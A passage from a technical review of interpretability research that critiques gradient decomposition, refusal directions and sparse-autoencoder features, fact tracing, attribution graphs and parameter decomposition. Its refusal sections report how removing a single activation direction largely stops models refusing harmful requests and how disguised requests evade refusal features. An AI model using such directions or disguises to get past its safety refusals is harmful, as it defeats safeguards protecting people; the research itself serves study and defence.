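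Rosser cites *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) as independent support because its gradient clustering recovered known groups with an F1 score of 98.7% (100% would mean no missed or misplaced examples). But those groups were search algorithms and the "teacher" models that wrote the training data, and texts by different authors may be much easier to separate than the skills that go into one text.

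If each gradient consists of one shared direction plus unrelated noise, an atom with a coherence of 0.1 accounts for roughly a tenth of a typical top document's gradient, measured by squared length. Random vectors with 2.2 million entries would score almost exactly zero, but real documents are likely to have something in common, such as the conversation format. The fair baseline is therefore the average similarity of randomly chosen documents. Rosser doesn't report it, which makes 0.1 hard to interpret.

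The score may also favour short answers. The five most coherent atoms all involve short or formulaic responses, and gradients can differ little when a response is only one or two words long. Sindlinger and colleagues' rankings had a similar bias towards very short texts. Moreover, coherence uses the original gradients, in which high-curvature directions dominate, so it brings back the distortion that step 2 was meant to remove. Comparing atoms with responses of similar length would help separate these effects from a real difference in quality.

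The top atom describes how the model answers factual questions. This is a real behaviour, but it is different from recalling a particular fact, and the atom shouldn't be taken as the place where the model stores facts. Its documents contain questions about many different facts and share a short answer format. Several weaker atoms are similar, including one for questions that ask for an example of something and one for answers that name a single entity. None of these atoms could be used to find the documents that taught the model that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Gemma had probably learned most of these facts before fine-tuning, and the gradients didn't cover the feed-forward networks or any of the original weights.

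### Steering with five atoms

Rosser chose five atoms to test by steering and tested each on 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and about 40 were neutral. Rosser steered at five strengths in each direction and used a text-pattern detector to check whether each response showed the behaviour. The table gives the highest and lowest rates of the behaviour across all ten settings.

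| Behaviour | Coherence | Without steering | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| "Refusal" (asking for missing input) | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The bulleted lists are the most convincing result. Their rate reached 94%, so the model must have used bullets in most of its answers to neutral questions as well. Damage to the model would be unlikely to produce so many well-formed lists, and the rate rose steadily with steering strength.

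The other increases are less impressive, and those of 1 and 5 percentage points could easily be noise. With 100 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and choosing the best of ten settings makes chance differences look larger. Rosser suggests that numbered lists were already close to a ceiling, since 58% is near the share of questions that invited them. But this explanation is incomplete, because the rate of bulleted lists rose far above that share.

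Three of the five atoms suppressed their behaviours to zero. With the other two, numbered lists still appeared in 8% of responses and code fell only from 42% to 28%. The code result doesn't support Rosser's claim that all five atoms could suppress their behaviours to near zero.

Even a fall to zero is limited evidence that an atom controls a particular behaviour. At high strengths, steering with the yes/no atom made the model incoherent, and incoherent responses rarely begin with "Yes" or "No". Rosser suggests that suppression is easier than amplification because it has to disrupt only one pathway, while amplification has to compete with many alternatives. A simpler possibility is that almost any sufficiently large change to the weights spoils a specific format. Steering along random directions of the same size would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such control. It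 also doesn't report whether the bulleted-list atom changes other behaviours, because each atom had its own questions and detector.

The "refusal" atoms concern missing input, so the fall from 50% to 0% is not evidence about safety refusal. The detector for the steered atom looked for clarification requests, and after suppression the model answered incomplete prompts with "Okay." Steering in the opposite direction made responses longer, and Rosser suggests that the atom may partly control how terse the model is. If so, the clarification requests could have disappeared because the replies became too short to contain them.

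Coherence didn't predict how well an atom would steer, as Rosser also notes. The two list atoms had the same coherence, but one raised its behaviour by 61 points and the other by 1. The yes/no atom was about six times as coherent as either and raised its behaviour by 12 points. Five atoms are too few to rule out a relationship, but they give no reason to expect the most coherent atoms to have the largest effects. Rosser regards most of the 457 atoms that scored below 0.1 as noise or broad mixtures. None of these was tested, so some may be as effective as the bulleted-list atom.

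Simple detectors counted a response as code if it contained a marked code block, and as a list if at least two lines started with a bullet. Rosser acknowledges that these detectors measure formatting and not deeper changes. They can't show whether the code ran or whether the yes/no answers were correct.

### The cost compared with one query at a time

Extracting the 5,000 gradients took 170 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, and the remaining steps took about 25 minutes on ordinary processors. These times exclude the EK-FAC calculation, which Rosser ran separately and which influence functions also need. The decomposition produces all 500 atoms at once, while influence functions would require 5,000 comparisons for each behaviour, or 2.5 million for 500 behaviours.

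At this scale, though, the comparisons take little compute. The projected gradients contain 34 million numbers, which fit easily in a laptop's memory. If a researcher stores them, each new query needs only its own gradient and 34 million multiplications, which take well under a second. Most of the compute goes into the training gradients, which both methods need. For a whole pretraining corpus, computing those gradients would take about as much compute as pretraining, as Grosse and colleagues found, and leaving out the query doesn't reduce that amount.

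Supervised methods can pay most of their costs in advance too. *STRIDE* (2026) first trains small adjustments to a model's activations, each of which imitates the effect of changing the weight of one subset of the training data. For a new query, it applies every adjustment in a batch of ordinary runs of the model and records how the output responds. If y lists the responses, M describes the subsets and w holds the influence of each training example, then ideally

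y ≈ Mw,

and the method solves for a w in which most entries are zero. A new query requires no further training and no new pass over the documents. What sets Gradient Atoms apart from such methods is that the user doesn't have to choose a behaviour, and any saving in computation is secondary.

Rosser presents the method as a complement to influence functions but reports no experiment that compares the two. One could retrain the model without the 143 documents on which the bulleted-list atom is active and measure how often it writes bulleted lists. That rate could be compared with the rates after removing 143 random documents and after removing the 143 with the highest influence on bulleted lists. Without such a test, the atoms show which documents have similar gradients and which directions change the output, but not which documents caused the behaviour.

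### Questions a fixed set of atoms can't answer

A dictionary may contain nothing close to the behaviour a researcher cares about. The 500 atoms span at most 500 of the 6,800 projected dimensions, and the projection has already removed most directions. One could compute the gradient of a new query and express it as a sum of atoms, but this would lose any part of the gradient outside their span. Rosser doesn't report how accurately the atoms reconstruct even the training gradients, so the size of the loss is unknown.

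Atoms are also too broad for many questions about individual documents. A typical atom is active on about 100 documents, and its coefficients measure how strongly each document's gradient contains the shared direction, not the effect of deleting that document. If only one document contains a fact, sparse dictionary learning is unlikely to produce an atom for that fact, but an influence function can still rank the document highly for a query about it.

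Finally, a gradient taken after training measures how a document would still change the model, rather than what the model has already learned from it. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the documents add up to zero, so if documents with bulleted lists push the weights one way, others must push them back. That fits the finding that one atom could both raise and lower the use of bullets. But a behaviour that the model has learned perfectly, and that no document pushes against, leaves almost no gradient to decompose. To find what produces that behaviour, researchers have to examine the trained model's activations or weights.

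## Refusal and factual recall in activations, with and without labels

Researchers have looked for refusal and factual recall in activations both by comparing labelled examples and by searching dictionaries learned without labels. The two approaches have produced different findings. Many studies combine them, using labels to pick the relevant entries from an unsupervised dictionary.

### A refusal direction from two sets of prompts

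The simplest labelled method is the difference in means. Researchers collect a set H of harmful prompts and a set B of harmless ones, record an activation x for each prompt at the same token and layer, and compute

r = (1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} x_i − (1/|B|) Σ_{i∈B} x_i.

Averaging removes most of the differences between prompts in the same set, so r mainly contains the difference between the two sets. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, so they relied on something along it to refuse. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, so that something was also enough to cause a refusal.

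The method mixes harm with anything else that differs between the two sets. Suppose an activation has two entries, one that rises with harmfulness and one that rises when a prompt mentions chemistry. If the harmful prompts average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (0, 0), then r = (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the pure harm direction (1, 0). Choosing harmless prompts that mention chemistry just as often would give r = (4, 0).

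As noted in the introduction, Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusal and for incomplete requests were more alike when both sets of prompts came from the same dataset. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset, so both directions also contained the difference between the two datasets, which can explain why they were more alike.

### Evidence for more than one direction

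A single direction can control refusal even if the model normally uses several. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole families of directions of the form

r = λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_k b_k, with every λ_i ≥ 0,

where the vectors b_i are perpendicular to one another. Such a family is a cone. With two vectors, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and the directions within a cone all affected refusal. The difference in means may therefore return one usable direction out of many. But Wollschläger and colleagues found the cones by optimising directions for their effect on refusal, which doesn't show that the model uses all of them on ordinary prompts.

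Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. When a disguised request got past a model's refusal training, the model could still represent it as harmful.

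Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. They fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing information and abilities.

Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusals. For example, the directions for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced moral judgements. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the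 model refuses.

Part of this uniformity may come from the measurements. When nearly every response is a refusal, a direction that is better at picking out harmful prompts looks the same as the others, although Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths. The classifier also counted expressions of confusion as refusals. A measure that separated the two would have shown that the directions have different effects.

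The removal experiments are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but in a test that pooled refused prompts from many categories, removing it changed only 2 to 14% of the refusals, depending on the model. One direction estimated from all 11 categories together accounted for most of the refusals. This suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a component, but that a direction from a single category often captures it poorly.

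### Choosing refusal features from a dictionary

An SAE can break a refusal direction into smaller parts. In the chemistry example, it might return one feature for harm and another for chemistry. A ranking based on the same two sets of prompts would select both, but a researcher could at least see that they were different.

How well an SAE's features match the refusal direction depends on the text used to train it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two SAEs for the same small Qwen chat model, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations. Each had 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training text. It took more than 32 features from the web SAE to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. The chat feature was active mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web feature closest to the refusal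 direction was active on mentions of harm more generally, often on words such as "bomb".

The report's explanation is that harmful requests are rare in web text, so an SAE gains little by giving them a feature. This fits the results with planted features, where SAEs mostly missed the rare ones. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of model, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. But the report covers only one model, with half a billion parameters, and one training run per SAE.

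Neither SAE used behavioural labels in training. The labels came in afterwards, when the researchers ranked features by the difference in their average activation on harmful and harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues did something similar, with a score they adapted from a study of factual recall by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025). For each feature j, the score is

Δ_j = f_j(refused) − f_j(answered),

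where f_j(refused) is the share of correctly refused harmful prompts on which the feature is active, and f_j(answered) is the same share for correctly answered harmless prompts. A feature active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75.

They kept the ten highest-scoring features for each kind of refusal. A small set of features appeared across the different kinds, and a larger set appeared in only one or a few, such as features for legal disclaimers. Steering with the average direction of the ten features reproduced the general increase in refusals, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. The shared features explain why directions that look different can have similar effects, which the directions alone could not show.

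O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, needed far fewer examples to find candidate features. They gave Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini one obviously dangerous request and recorded which SAE features were active while the model refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. He and colleagues later used the same approach with Qwen3.

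O'Brien and colleagues describe feature steering as unsupervised because it doesn't require contrasting sets of labelled prompts. Labels came back at the next step, though. They tested the candidates on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe prompts. Amplifying this feature had large side effects:

| Measure | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
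|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so extra refusals don't explain the loss of accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that features for refusal may be entangled with general abilities. Alternatively, holding any feature at a high value may push activations outside their normal range and damage the model. In either case, a feature that reliably increases refusals isn't necessarily a feature for refusal alone.

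### From recognising harm to refusing

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) relied even more on labels in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They first computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. In each layer, they kept the ten SAE features whose directions were closest to it. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the first word of a refusal, usually "I", and kept the 20 with the largest effects. When they used the gradient method without first selecting features by direction, it often returned irrelevant ones.

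Yeo and colleagues repeated the search on each of seven categories of harmful request to separate recognising harm from refusing. They treated the features that appeared in all seven categories (7 in Gemma 2 2B and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B) as refusal features, and the category-specific ones as harm features.

This classification rests on an assumption, since a general harm feature would also appear in every category. The interventions give the classification some support. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a random set of features 100 times larger reduced it by 5% and 19%. These results are consistent with the model recognising a particular kind of harm, which then activates general refusal features.

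Disguised harmful requests provide further evidence. Yeo and colleagues compared each disguised request with a plainly worded version. The table shows how much lower the features' activations were on the disguised version:

| Model and features | When the model complied | When the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma: refusal features | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma: harm features | 49% | 30% |
| Llama: refusal features | 40% | 10% |
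| Llama: harm features | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal features were much less active when a disguised request succeeded. In Llama, the harm features barely changed, so the model apparently still represented the request as harmful but didn't refuse it. Zhao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with labelled directions. In Gemma, disguising the request also weakened the harm features.

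*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) also starts from a labelled refusal direction and uses SAE features to study how Gemma 2 2B produces it. In all these studies, the dictionary helps to explain a behaviour that the researchers had already located. Simpler labelled methods often detect or control a known concept better than SAEs do, as Peng and colleagues point out, but for refusal the SAE adds a division of the behaviour into parts.

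Those parts may still be incomplete. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which contribute to refusal only after other features have been suppressed. A search for features active on ordinary refusals would miss them.

### Refusal features found by comparing two models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found refusal features without using harmful and harmless labels to select them. They compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and looked for features specific to the chat model.

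Their tool was a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature j has a single activation for a given text but two directions, d_j^base and d_j^chat, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the activations of the two models. If the base model doesn't use a feature, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Minder and colleagues therefore score each feature by

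Δ_norm(j) = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)].

A feature with a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.05 scores ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. Any score above 0.9 counts as "chat-only", and a score near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally.

With the usual L1 penalty, most of the chat-only features were false positives. The penalty can push a weak base direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature. The base model may also represent the same concept through a different combination of features. Minder and colleagues mostly avoided both errors by replacing the L1 penalty with a BatchTopK rule.

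The remaining chat-only features included several for refusal. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, and another on a remark expressing dislike of French people but not on a question about building a bomb. A feature for missing information from the user was separate from the safety features. This matches the distinction that Joad and colleagues found by comparing labelled sets of prompts, but here it was found without anyone supplying the categories.

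The only supervision in the ranking was knowing which of the two models had been tuned for chat. People still chose which features to describe, and they would have recognised refusal easily because it is a familiar result of chat tuning. The comparison also requires a suitable earlier version of the model and works only for behaviours that changed between the two versions.

To test the features, Minder and colleagues added their contributions to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities were from those of the real chat model. For nine tokens near the start of the response, adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 top-ranked features reduced the gap by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. Each half contains more than 1,500 features, so the test can't show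 what a single refusal feature does.

The crosscoder's complete set of features closed 78% of the gap near the start of the response but only 59% over full responses, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A search through the dictionary would miss whatever that part contributes to the chat model's behaviour.

### Tracing one fact through GPT-2 XL

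The main labelled method for factual recall is causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores one clean activation at a time. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the seven-token prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" gives 336 activations to test. If the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.401, that activation scores 0.4.

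High scores appear at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, because the model predicts its answer from that token. They also appear at the last token of the subject, "le" in "Needle", in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues traced this second effect mainly to the MLPs and proposed that these MLPs store facts about the subject.

They tested the proposal with an editing method called ROME, which changes a single MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. A good edit should also work when someone rephrases the question, and should leave facts about similar subjects alone. When they used ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the model always learned the new fact but then gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of questions about similar subjects.

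ROME worked best when applied at the last token of the subject. Its edits carried over best to rephrased questions when made at layer 18, close to the layers with the highest average tracing scores. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

Averages across facts can match even if tracing doesn't show where individual facts are stored. If tracing does locate individual facts, a fact whose tracing score peaks at layer 20 should be easier to edit there than a fact whose score peaks at layer 8. Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that a fact's tracing results didn't predict which MLP layer was best for editing it. They could often change a fact in layers where its tracing score was low.

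They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or making it more prominent. Tracing scores were related to success for one kind, but even there the choice of layer predicted success much better. Some layers are easier to edit, whichever fact is involved.

Part of the explanation may be that each layer adds its output to a running total. An edit in one layer can outweigh information that another layer added, so a successful edit doesn't show that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. Causal tracing also measures activations on one prompt, and an activation can carry information from the weights of several earlier layers. This would fit Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts depend on several layers.

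Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of how editing damages a small artificial model, used it to compare the model's two layers. The researchers edited the first MLP, which had the higher score. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, that score is weak evidence for the choice, though the choice may still have been a good one.

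### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues used SAE features to study how a model recognises that it knows something about a person or place. They grouped entities, including basketball players, films and cities, by whether the model could correctly recall facts about them. They then ranked each SAE feature by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, a score that Joad and colleagues later adapted for refusal. The SAE was not given labels showing which entities the model knew. These labels came from the model's own answers and were first used to rank the features.

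Some of the features worked across several types of entity. Strengthening an unknown-entity feature made the chat model more likely to decline a question about an entity it knew, and strengthening a known-entity feature made the model more likely to invent facts about an entity it didn't know. These features influence whether the model tries to answer, but they don't contain the answer. The same known-entity feature could be active for both the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, so it can't explain why the model answers "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is.

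*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects recognising an entity to declining to answer. The model declines by default when asked about a person or thing, but features for a recognised entity suppress this default and allow an answer. If the model recognises a name but can recall little else about it, the suppression may still happen, and the model then makes up an answer.

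*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a small model's refusals with its wrong answers, using an SAE that represents each activation with 50 of 32,768 features. Several features contribute to the difference, but only one accounts for the causal effect on refusal. That feature promotes the word "as", which opens the refusals, in both English and Chinese. The paper found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The strongest features there concerned the topic of the question, its phrasing or the format of the answer.

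If wrong answers happen because nothing stopped the model from answering, there may be no separate feature for making things up. But a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because SAEs miss many planted features. The refusal result is also limited, because a feature that produces the first word of a refusal may come after the decision to refuse and so may explain little about why the model refused.

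None of these entity features corresponds to a single fact. Methods that split up the weights rather than the activations can look for components that particular facts depend on.

### A two-step fact as a graph

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. Causal tracing can show which activations affect the answer, but not whether any of them represents Texas.

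Lindsey and colleagues investigated this with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on one prompt. They make a graph in several steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the outputs of MLPs from a sparse set of features. This step uses no behavioural labels.
2. Choose a prompt and the output to explain.
3. Build a replacement model in which these features take the place of the MLPs. The attention patterns stay fixed at their values on the chosen prompt, and error terms make up for whatever the features fail to reconstruct.
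4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, then remove the weak connections.
5. Group the remaining features by meaning and test the groups by changing their activations in the original model.

Fixing parts of the model in step 3 makes features affect one another linearly. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of that activation adds 1.5 to a Texas feature, the Dallas feature adds 3 in total.

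In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These, together with features for naming a capital, led to features that promoted "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the answer changed as expected from the graph.

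Nobody had labelled any examples of Texas, so the researchers did discover part of the mechanism from the graph. But they chose both the prompt and the output, so they were explaining a behaviour they had already identified. Peng and colleagues count this work as discovering unknown concepts because the user doesn't know in advance which concepts the model will use, but that is true only of the intermediate steps.

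An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, and the model might answer another question about capitals by a different route. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same circuit in ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether such graphs need a learned dictionary. They used the model's own MLP neurons, which need no further training. Researchers had often avoided neurons because many respond to several unrelated concepts.

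Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared SAE features with the wrong part of the MLP. An MLP first computes a large set of neuron activations using a nonlinear function, then mixes them through a matrix to produce its output. Earlier studies used the entries of that output. The activations before mixing are a more natural choice because the nonlinear function is applied to each one separately.

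They tested both on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measured quantity m is the difference between the two logits. To test a circuit C, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and calculated

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit replaced. If m is 6 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 5.5 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/5 = 0.9. They also replaced only the units in the circuit, which should destroy the preference if the circuit includes everything important.

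Using neuron activations instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed on a given prompt, much as attribution graphs do, and needs one backward pass instead of the ten that Arora and colleagues used for the older method. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

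The evidence for equal sparsity comes mainly from this grammatical task, which is simpler than refusal, but it still weakens one argument for SAEs. If a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour, finding a small set of SAE features for it doesn't show that the SAE has uncovered units that were hard to see by looking at neurons.

Arora and colleagues then returned to the Dallas question, for which their method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups found by Lindsey and colleagues. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the model's top answer, in ways that fitted the group's label.

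Finding a similar explanation with a different model and a different kind of component is encouraging. But Arora and colleagues already knew the earlier categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which made a match more likely. Some group names also don't fit all of their neurons well. The "Dallas" group has one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

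Arora and colleagues' test on 50 questions like the one about Dallas is more convincing. They varied the strength of one "say a capital" neuron, and in most cases this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore had a consistent effect on the second step of the reasoning, and finding it did not require training a dictionary.

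The table compares what researchers had to know before using each method.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Found | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (Arditi and colleagues) | Harmful and harmless prompts | One direction with a strong effect on refusal in each of 13 models | Removing and adding the direction |
| SAE features from one refusal (O'Brien and colleagues) | One refused request, then 250 prompts to choose a feature | A feature that increases refusals but reduces general accuracy | Amplifying the feature |
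| SAE features near the refusal direction (Yeo and colleagues) | Harmful and harmless prompts, plus categories of harm | Harm features that activate shared refusal features | Suppressing features, with random features as a control |
| Crosscoder (Minder and colleagues) | The base and chat versions of a model | Separate features for several kinds of refusal and for missing information | Adding large groups of features to the base model's activations |
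| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | A fact, its subject and the right answer | Important activations at the end of the subject's name | Restoring activations and editing weights; Hase and colleagues found that tracing doesn't predict the best layer to edit |
| SAE features for entities (Ferrando and colleagues) | Entities sorted by whether the model knows facts about them | Features for known and unknown entities | Strengthening the features |
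| Attribution graph (Lindsey and colleagues) | A prompt and an output | Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin | Replacing Texas features with California features |
| Neuron circuit (Arora and colleagues) | A prompt and the outputs to explain | A similar two-step circuit without a learned dictionary | Changing groups of neurons, and one neuron across 50 questions |

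## Splitting weights into parts that can be removed

Activations contain the features that a network's circuits extract, but reveal little about how the circuits extract them. For example, an SAE feature for Texas can show that a model represents Texas while it answers a question about Dallas, but not which weights the model used to get from Dallas to Texas. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) gives this as a reason to decompose the weights instead.

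Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that a transcoder, a variant of the SAE that imitates an MLP, has a different architecture from the model. It can carry out computations that the model couldn't, so an explanation of the transcoder may not explain the model. Any combination of pieces of the weights, by contrast, is a set of weights the original network could have had.

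*Interpretability in Parameter Space* aimed to split a network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with each input needing only a few pieces. In its method, every piece was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many pieces an input would use. Apollo Research, which did the work, reports that the method largely succeeded on toy networks but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together.

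### Rank-one pieces and causal importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices, or subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of an activation x with one direction, v_c, and adds that multiple of another direction, u_c, to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, just as an SAE can have more features than the activation has dimensions.

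Some mechanisms need several subcomponents. The explainer *making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes a hypothetical model that stores the time of day as an angle and adds three hours by rotating it 45 degrees. Two subcomponents are enough for this rotation, whereas a transcoder would need separate features for many different times.

For every input x, each subcomponent has a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. At 0, one can remove any fraction of the subcomponent without changing the network's output. At 1, it has to stay at full strength. Small networks, one per subcomponent, learn to predict these values from v_c · x. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask,

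m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. With an importance of 0.4 and a random number of 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The subcomponents and the importance predictors train together on four losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
- **Stochastic reconstruction:** the difference between the outputs of the original network and the randomly masked one.
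- **Layerwise reconstruction:** the same difference with masks in only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal.
- **Minimality:** the sum of g_c(x)^p over all subcomponents, for some positive power p. Without this loss, SPD could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and never remove anything.

None of these losses uses behavioural labels. SPD removes parts of the network and measures what happens, whereas gradient atoms and Chrisman and colleagues' method decompose gradients and so rely on the effects of very small changes to the weights.

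### Why the masks are random

Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once and checking that the output stays the same is not a sufficient test. For example, let W be the two-dimensional identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and suppose that two common inputs are x = (1, 0) and y = (0.6, 0.8).

One way to split W is into A, which reads from and writes to the direction (1, 0), and B, which does the same for (0, 1). B maps input x to zero, so only A is needed for x, while both parts are needed for y.

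W can also be split into P, which reads and writes (1, 0), Q, which reads and writes (0.6, 0.8), and a remainder R = W − P − Q, which is a sum of two more subcomponents. Now x needs only P and y needs only Q. This split looks sparser, but only because it has a separate piece for each common input, while the network has one general mechanism for all of them.

The table shows the output for x under the second split, with P at full strength:

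| Mask on Q | Mask on R | Output for x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | 0 | (1.18, 0.24) |
| 1 | 0 | (1.36, 0.48) |

Q and R have opposite effects on x, so removing both leaves the output correct, but removing them by different amounts does not. Random masks remove them by different amounts, so Q and R must count as important for x, and the second split loses its apparent advantage. The first split passes the test because B can have any strength without affecting x.

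Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the same problem. Someone could make a separate component for every training example, fitted to reproduce the network's output on that example alone. If the only test were to remove all the other components at once, these components would pass perfectly, even though they would form a lookup table with no information about how the network works.

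Random masks don't remove all ambiguity. If inputs came from every direction equally often, any other pair of perpendicular directions would work as well as A and B, as with the rotated dictionaries discussed earlier. Both subcomponents would then be important for almost every input, and researchers could group them into a single mechanism.

### Recovering known mechanisms in toy networks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey first tested SPD on a network that compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. This network is known to use one column of its weight matrix for each feature. SPD had 20 subcomponents, of which five matched the five columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity between the columns and their best matches was 1.000, and the lengths were correct to within 1%. SPD did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions.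 The earlier method had found pieces that were about 10% too short.

They then inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature network. SPD used two subcomponents for it, the fewest that can add up to a two-dimensional identity matrix, even though more were available. The earlier method failed on this network.

A harder case was a network that used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions of the form y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i). SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and each used nearly the same neurons as the original network for that function. SPD split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which suggests that they form a single mechanism.

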